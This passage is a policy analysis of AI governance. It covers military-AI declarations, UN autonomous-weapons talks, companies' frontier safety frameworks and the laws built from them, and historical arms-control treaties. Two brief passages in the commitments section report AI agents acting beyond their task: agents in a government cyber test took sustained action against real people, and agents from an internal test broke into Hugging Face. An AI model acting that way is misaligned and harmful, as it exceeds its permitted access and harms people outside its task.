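| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Review weapons legally; keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 61 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | Did not endorse |
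| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Test systems throughout their lives; keep audit trails; report incidents | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Absent |

The count for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, although news reports put it above 60. The other figures come from Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

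In the Hague text, published by REAIM (2023), governments recognised that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage". They also warned that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause accidental harm. None of the civil summit declarations acknowledges as openly that governments have an incentive to race. The governments at The Hague promised little beyond further dialogue.

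The American declaration goes further, stating that endorsing states "will" implement its ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through each one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*; Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Under the measures, senior officials should oversee the development of systems with serious consequences, and operators should learn enough about a system's limits to avoid trusting it blindly. Armies should also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. AI developers made a comparable promise about their own models in Paris three years later.

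The measures, however, contained little that was new for the United States. Steene and Jenks trace the one on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles, and they cite the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. By Downs and colleagues' definition, the declaration was shallow for the United States, which wrote it, though it may have been deeper for armies that had no such reviews. It also gives rivals no way to check on each other. Systems have to be auditable, but only by a state's own defence staff.

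DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia may have stayed away because of who wrote the declaration rather than what was in it. Some evidence supports this in China's case. According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, China endorsed the Hague text but recommended working through the United Nations when the Americans presented their own framework there.

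In Seoul, governments were more specific about the dangers, which they said included an arms race. But the text they produced, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), uses the word "commit" only three times, each time about more talks or help with skills. The governments also stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that China was among roughly 30 countries that attended without endorsing the text. China's main objection was to the sentence on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

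The A Coruña text, REAIM's intended step from principles to practice, is the most practical of the three. It covers certification, training before operational use and investigations after something goes wrong. It also has many escape clauses. Governments would share information on their policies "where consistent with national security", and would consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis without committing to them.

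Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the joint declaration on military AI at the close of the meeting, and ten more did so later. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tensions between the United States and Europe, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number of endorsers fell as the text became more demanding, whereas at the civil summits it rose as the text became less demanding. Both trends fit a trade-off between how many countries sign and how much they commit to.

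The United States also withdrew because its policy had changed more than the text had. In January 2026, the Department of War published an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI. Just Security also reports that work on the Political Declaration, which had progressed to working groups, stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

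### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, show that most governments want some international rules for such weapons. In 2023, 164 states voted for an Austrian resolution on the subject and five voted against: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 161 votes to three, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. In 2025 the vote was 156 to five, and the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against, as did Russia.

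Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest, because the resolutions asked for very little. The first requested governments' views and a report. The next two called for two days of consultations in New York and for experts in Geneva to finish their existing work. By November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

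The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to consider what an agreement might contain, but did not authorise the group to negotiate one. Russia held up the 2023 meeting for more than a day by refusing to confirm its rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The experts later discussed a draft that, as quoted by ThePrint, would require "context appropriate human judgment and control". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate from this draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026.

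At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. On 21 November the parties settled for asking the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

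*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the others talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, states that wanted a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

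Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. All except Israel had endorsed the A Coruña text earlier that year. These governments were evidently willing to state principles about military AI, including human responsibility for it, as long as the principles were not legally binding.

The consensus rule in Geneva makes the parties look less supportive of an agreement than they are. One state can block what all the others support, whereas the host of a civil summit can publish a declaration without the governments that dislike it. Supporters could take a treaty to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. A treaty without such powers can also lose members when they feel threatened. Several European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines because of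 threats from Russia, which never joined it.

### Whether rivalry matters more for armies

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text on military AI, and two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration on civil AI. The two governments may object to detailed commitments of any kind, not only military ones. The A Coruña text had provisions on testing and incident reports, while the New Delhi declaration had almost no safety provisions. Neither country signed the civil text that governments and companies agreed in Paris that November, which was more specific than the New Delhi declaration.

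American officials also give similar reasons for opposing rules on military and civil AI. In October 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. It warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and American soldiers, and said that deciding AI's future at the United Nations would stifle innovation. The White House has made the same arguments against rules for civil AI, apart from the mention of soldiers.

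Officials' statements about their rivals are better evidence that competition has a stronger effect on military texts. Ruben Brekelmans, the defence minister of the Netherlands, which helped to found the summits, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. He named Russia and China as moving very fast. His account is more direct than most of the evidence for the civil declarations, where the influence of competition mostly has to be inferred from drafts and timing.

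Rivalry between governments affects some promises more than others. An army gains from testing its weapons even if its enemy doesn't, because testing makes a drone less likely to attack its own side. This helps explain why Ukraine endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña texts while it was using AI-enabled drones in a war. A requirement that a person approve each target is harder to accept, because approval takes time and is impossible if the enemy jams the link between operator and drone. An army that follows such a rule could lose to one that doesn't, so rivalry should obstruct binding rules on human control far more than promises to test. The dispute in Geneva fits this prediction, though a general dislike of binding law would also explain part of it.

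Military competition can also weaken civil safety commitments. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A developer that has promised to restrict dangerous uses of its models may therefore have to choose between keeping that promise and keeping Pentagon contracts.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

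In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people rather than AI should decide whether to launch a nuclear attack, according to RSIS. They announced this publicly but signed no formal agreement. Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul text because of its sentence on the same subject.

The wording may explain why China agreed to the statement with Biden but not to the Seoul text. In Seoul, governments called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which could cover software that searches satellite images for missile launches, or systems that pass on orders. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision itself, which left both militaries free to use AI in almost everything that leads up to it. Xi was also making the promise to an equal, rather than adding China's name to a text that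 American allies had organised.

The promise was narrow, and keeping it required little sacrifice. A leader gains very little from handing the launch decision to a machine, while a false alarm could destroy both countries. In the two-state game, catastrophe in this case is so damaging that each side does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Neither president could inspect the software in the other's command system, but neither needed to trust the other. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders could give up more by making the promise, since automatic retaliation might then look useful.

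Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to let other countries set the terms. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, although an expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on human control of them. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear powers that want no conditions on their arsenals. The organisers may also have hoped that it would bring China back, but it did not.

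After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding on military decisions. If it requires that humans always be involved, it covers drones and ordinary air strikes as well as nuclear launches. No written statement released after the talks confirmed his account. In Geneva, where the conference on autonomous weapons ended two days later, the United States was still arguing for voluntary norms.

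An unwritten understanding creates no legal duty, so it is compatible with that position. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. A commander who chose an area in the morning and let drones look for targets there all day could claim to have complied.

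## Whether governments and companies keep these commitments

It is hard to prove that a government has broken a promise as vague as keeping humans "involved" in military decisions. Several promises about civil AI are easier to check, because governments or companies named something they would produce and sometimes gave a date. Lawmakers in Europe and two American states have since made parts of the companies' promises legally binding.

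### What governments promised one another

Ministers promised in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the promise as the first of its kind. The ministers missed their deadline, and in December 2026 governments still had no shared thresholds.

The Paris statement gives no reason for dropping the plan for a shared threshold. Competition is a plausible reason, because a threshold would first restrict the country with the most capable models. France's broader agenda could also explain it.

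Governments set up the network of safety institutes that leaders had called for in Seoul. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

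The network's work has narrowed but continues. Members compare methods of testing models, and in July 2026 they published guidance on best practice. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the purpose as building trust and supporting "confident adoption". The United States has remained a member while rejecting global governance of AI, probably because better tests help American developers without restricting them.

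An institute also usually depends on developers for models to test. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the British institute access to its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. If OpenAI did refuse, it didn't do so for long. In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on two OpenAI models tested with their safeguards off. Those tests would have been difficult without the company's help.

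The refusals came at a bad time for the institute. In August it had reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its work. This is the institute's own account of its progress, but few public bodies have made such specific promises about AI safety and accounted for them within two months.

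The American government has been less open. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Neither Congress nor a foreign government can tell from the public record whether officials and companies are following the framework, however strict it may be.

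Governments have most reliably kept their commitment to the scientific assessment they backed after Bletchley. Both editions were ready for the summits that followed, and the experts published two updates between the two editions. This promise was easy to keep because the report doesn't oblige any government to act, but the report is still useful for checking other promises. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), counted how many companies had published the safety frameworks that signatories promised in Seoul.

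### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company can reduce it, and to publish a framework explaining its approach by the time of the Paris summit. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below a threshold (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

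This promise was stronger than any that governments made in Seoul, because it could stop a company from releasing a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that tolerates more risk can keep the promise more easily.

When the deadline arrived in February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Compliance then improved, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found the same number in September 2026, so eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one about 19 months after the deadline.

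METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as companies without a framework. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Mistral later signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, so a company can still get credit for making a new safety commitment when it has not kept an earlier one.

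The twelve companies with frameworks include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, so the frameworks cover a much larger share of American frontier developers than of the signatories overall. They cover no Chinese frontier developers, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are among the eight companies without a framework.

Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities to the Seoul text, such as promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. They also cite a survey by the research group Concordia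 AI, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk test results. Rivalry has evidently not stopped companies in the two countries from making similar promises, but American companies have little evidence that their Chinese competitors are keeping theirs.

### How strong the frameworks are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the twelve frameworks. Nine of them defined capability levels that would require new protections. Nine included conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Only six had all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the Seoul signatories had therefore published all three. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a company could define its thresholds by estimated risk instead of capability.

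METR recorded whether a framework had each element, but not how demanding that element was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

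Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new industry with aviation is harsh. They also scored written frameworks, so a careful company with a brief framework could score badly. But some of the faults they found would matter by any standard. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it is unclear who could veto a release. Several companies measure a model's danger relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their frameworks.

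Companies also rewrite their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In one of these changes, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of accelerating AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024, with one that had no number or dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

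In their own accounts of these revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements. Someone who reads only these accounts would therefore think the frameworks had become stricter than they have.

But the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, slightly under half of all significant changes weakened commitments. A third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta, and a new commitment may matter much less than the one a company removed. No other person checked Zhu's judgements. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic's framework was one of those being studied. The general pattern is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

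Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the clearest case of competition undoing a safety commitment. The company, which had the highest-scoring framework, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, which follow the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

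Anthropic had earlier acted on its framework when it had less to lose. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a dangerous level of capability, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy required. These included better security against theft and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A framework can therefore change how a company releases a model, even if competition makes the company reluctant to promise a pause.

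Companies have an uneven record on other voluntary promises too. The November 2025 update to the international safety report cites a study that found they did the most to show where AI-generated content comes from, for instance by watermarking it, and the least to protect their models from theft. This may be partly because outsiders can see a watermark more easily than good security.

### The New Delhi company commitments

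The Frontier AI Impact Commitments are the promises on usage data and language testing that companies made in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but the promise on testing has no deadline.

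Neither promise was due by December 2026. The companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting system for the G7's 2023 code of conduct, so outsiders should be able to check whether the usage data appears. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. These promises would be a modest start. Competition gives a company little reason to break them, because it can publish usage data and test its model in Swahili without slowing down.

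### From voluntary promise to law

Between July and December 2025, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that require or encourage companies to write frameworks much like those from Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the code, and one that doesn't sign must show it another way. California's law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act apply directly to large developers.

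Most of the details in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The maximum European fine comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025; the act's duties began that August | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
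| Safety framework | Write one before placing a model on the market and send it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the act | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

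Both state laws also require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of their own models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). These reports cover a real danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test rather than a public product. According to the same paper, developers could understate these risks if no outsider checks their reports, though their incentive to mislead is weak.

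These laws make publishing a framework a duty rather than a promise, but companies still decide most of what goes in it. In the passages that METR quotes, SB 53 requires the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and under the EU code each company defines its own measurable tiers of risk. A Californian company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

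Anthropic dropped its pause promise the month after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not protect the strictest part of the best-known framework. Zhu also found no improvement in how clearly companies report changes to their frameworks. Companies failed to identify 60% of significant changes in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five since, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

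### How much the Seoul text contributed

Zhang and colleagues say that company frameworks informed the laws in all three places. The best evidence for California is the law itself. According to a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers were reporting enough.

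The passage attributes the practice of publishing frameworks to the industry rather than the Seoul summit, and the practice did begin before the summit. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, two months before Bletchley. European governments were also arguing about rules for general-purpose models that autumn. Haydn Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by September 2024 lawmakers had proposed bills on frontier AI in Congress, California and elsewhere. New York's law has nearly the same text as California's, so California's law was its immediate model.

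The Seoul commitments more clearly helped the practice spread. According to the November 2025 update to the international safety report, companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year the Seoul deadline fell. Some of these companies may have been preparing for European law instead. But without Seoul, the practice might have been limited to a few companies, making it harder for California's lawmakers to call it best practice. The summit therefore probably made the laws easier to pass, but there is no good evidence that they depended on it.

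### Cheap talk or first drafts of law

Critics of declarations see them as promises that governments and companies can make and break without consequence, and that let them look responsible while they race. The Midas Project warned in 2025 that companies could profit from the reputation that safety promises bring even if they don't keep them. Considerable evidence supports this view. Governments dropped the thresholds, eight companies never published a full framework, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because others might not pause.

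It is harder to show that the promises made racing easier by reassuring regulators or voters. In California, lawmakers instead used the voluntary frameworks as evidence that regulation was feasible, and the gaps in them as evidence that it was necessary. The promises companies made in Seoul also made it easier to show that they had fallen short.

In 2024, Belfield took the more hopeful view that summits and institutes were the first steps towards an international AI agency. The institutes would run tests and strengthen their network, governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, and monitoring and inspections would follow. Two years later, the institutes are running tests, and their network has survived two changes in US policy and a change of name. But the process has stalled at the next step because governments have not agreed on the safeguards that an agency would monitor. Belfield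 expected the process to take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy, so this setback does not disprove the prediction.

The hopeful view fits domestic law much better than it fits relations between governments. A parliament can require every company in its market to follow the same rule, so each has less reason to fear acting alone. California has unusual influence because Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their competitors are based there. But a Californian law does not bind Chinese developers that don't operate in the state, and the United States has no comparable federal law. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require companies to have frameworks. If it did, companies in both countries would have similar duties without a treaty, although each government would still need a way to tell whether the other was enforcing them.

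## Earlier agreements between rivals on new technologies

Since 1899, governments have tried several times to limit a new technology that some of them hoped to exploit before their rivals did. As with AI, they needed ways to check on each other. Nearly all the resulting agreements were treaties, with legal duties that the AI declarations lack. Governments kept some of these duties for decades but let others lapse or broke them in secret, so legal force alone can't explain which agreements worked.

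### Bombs from balloons

In December 1898 Russia, which was struggling to pay for the modern artillery its rivals were buying, proposed topics for a peace conference at The Hague. One was a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but people speculated a lot about what aircraft might do in future wars.

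In July 1899, delegates at the Hague Peace Conference agreed to ban the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. The *Declaration (IV,1) to Prohibit for the Term of Five Years the Launching* also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". Despite its name, it was a treaty that governments had to ratify. It applied only to wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. The parties arranged no inspections and needed none, because an army would notice an attack from the air.

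Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but an American officer, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to accept a five-year ban instead. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to win a battle and would mostly hurt bystanders, whereas better aircraft might one day hit military targets precisely and shorten wars. The ban in effect covered only the period in which the governments expected the weapon to be useless.

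The ban in the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's list of parties on Overheid.nl. China had ratified the declaration less than ten months earlier.

When governments met again in 1907, the Wright brothers had already flown and Count Zeppelin's airships could stay up for hours. The new declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, reprinted in *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives* (1915), was to last until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign it. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, ratified it in November 1909 (UK Treaty Series, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910). Louis Blériot had flown across the Channel four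 months earlier, and Britain relied on its navy for protection, so it had good reason to want aerial bombing banned.

The First World War broke out before the third conference could meet, so the ban never formally expired. But it did not apply to that war, because several of the main belligerents were not parties to it. Italian airmen had already dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Belgian, French and British cities during the war.

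A milder rule from 1907 attracted much wider support. Most of the great powers ratified a ban on attacking undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase delegates chose with aircraft in mind. These governments were willing to limit how they used the new weapon but not to give it up, and even that limit did little to restrain them in the wars that followed.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He then presented a plan under which the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

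Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic science, adapted his plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants did not trust inspections alone to stop a country from making bombs. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

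Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded that violators face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no Security Council member could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that vanity was one of his motives, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report.

The order of the steps was a more basic problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them in the meantime. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, it would give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

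Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under his plan, governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each state would punish violations under its own law. This would have disarmed the United States almost immediately, with little to stop the Soviet Union from continuing to develop atomic weapons in secret.

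Much of the public argument was about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was strategically irrelevant, because if a country broke the agreement, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission, if necessary by going to war. But Baruch had stressed the veto's importance to Americans so strongly that he had little room left to compromise on it.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its atomic programme during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

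Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes might have been enough to produce it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Many American officials expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

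Better diplomacy would therefore probably not have saved the plan. Stalin might have rejected even a fair order of steps, so it would be wrong to blame Baruch's version alone. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

AI governance researchers have mostly drawn cautionary lessons from the episode, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). One study it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Others have nonetheless revived the idea of international control, since the United States briefly made such a radical plan its official policy despite having the most to lose from it.

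### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear tests were easier to limit than nuclear weapons. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces the idea of limiting tests to a Soviet disarmament proposal of May 1955, which also called for closing all foreign military bases. The United States could not accept that without abandoning its allies in Europe, and Kimball and Boese consider most such offers from those years propaganda.

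The first pause in nuclear testing was much like a political declaration, because it relied on promises without a treaty. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each stopped testing while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. The United States followed the same month, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. After that, the United States refused to suspend underground tests again without a formal agreement.

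Worldwide worry about radioactive fallout helped to restart the talks. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded more than 550 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also helped, because it had brought the two governments close to nuclear war and made both eager to reduce tensions.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still could not agree on how to detect an underground nuclear test, which can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. According to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations in each nuclear power's territory, while the Americans and British asked for seven of each in April 1963.

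The gap looks small, but Khrushchev soon withdrew even the inspections he had offered. He thought they would help Western spies, and he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and not the bacon. American generals were just as suspicious of the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, recalled them warning that the Soviets might cheat by testing behind the moon.

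On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the nuclear test ban. He had rejected much the same idea in 1961. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space without entering the other's territory, so a ban on those tests needed no inspectors. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days.

The inspection dispute might have gone differently a little later. By 1965 the American disarmament agency believed that better detection had made three inspections a year as effective as seven had been in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, because inspectors are of little use unless someone first notices a suspicious tremor. They also thought secret tests could shift the military balance. Better detection could narrow the disagreement over the number of inspections, but it couldn't settle how much cheating each government was prepared to risk.

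The treaty was legally binding, but the text published in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* allows a party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its "supreme interests". Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and the treaty has no article on inspections.

Governments checked on each other from a distance. The US Air Force already ran a worldwide network that could detect the sound, tremors and debris from an explosion, and it secretly helped Britain set up more stations. The Air Force detected debris from a Soviet underground test in January 1965. An American test in Nevada in December 1970 sent radioactive particles into Canada.

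Neither government drew much attention to these leaks. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), American officials described a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them. Verification let both governments detect possible violations, but they preferred to protect the treaty and their own testing programmes from public criticism.

France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, and 125 countries now belong to it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

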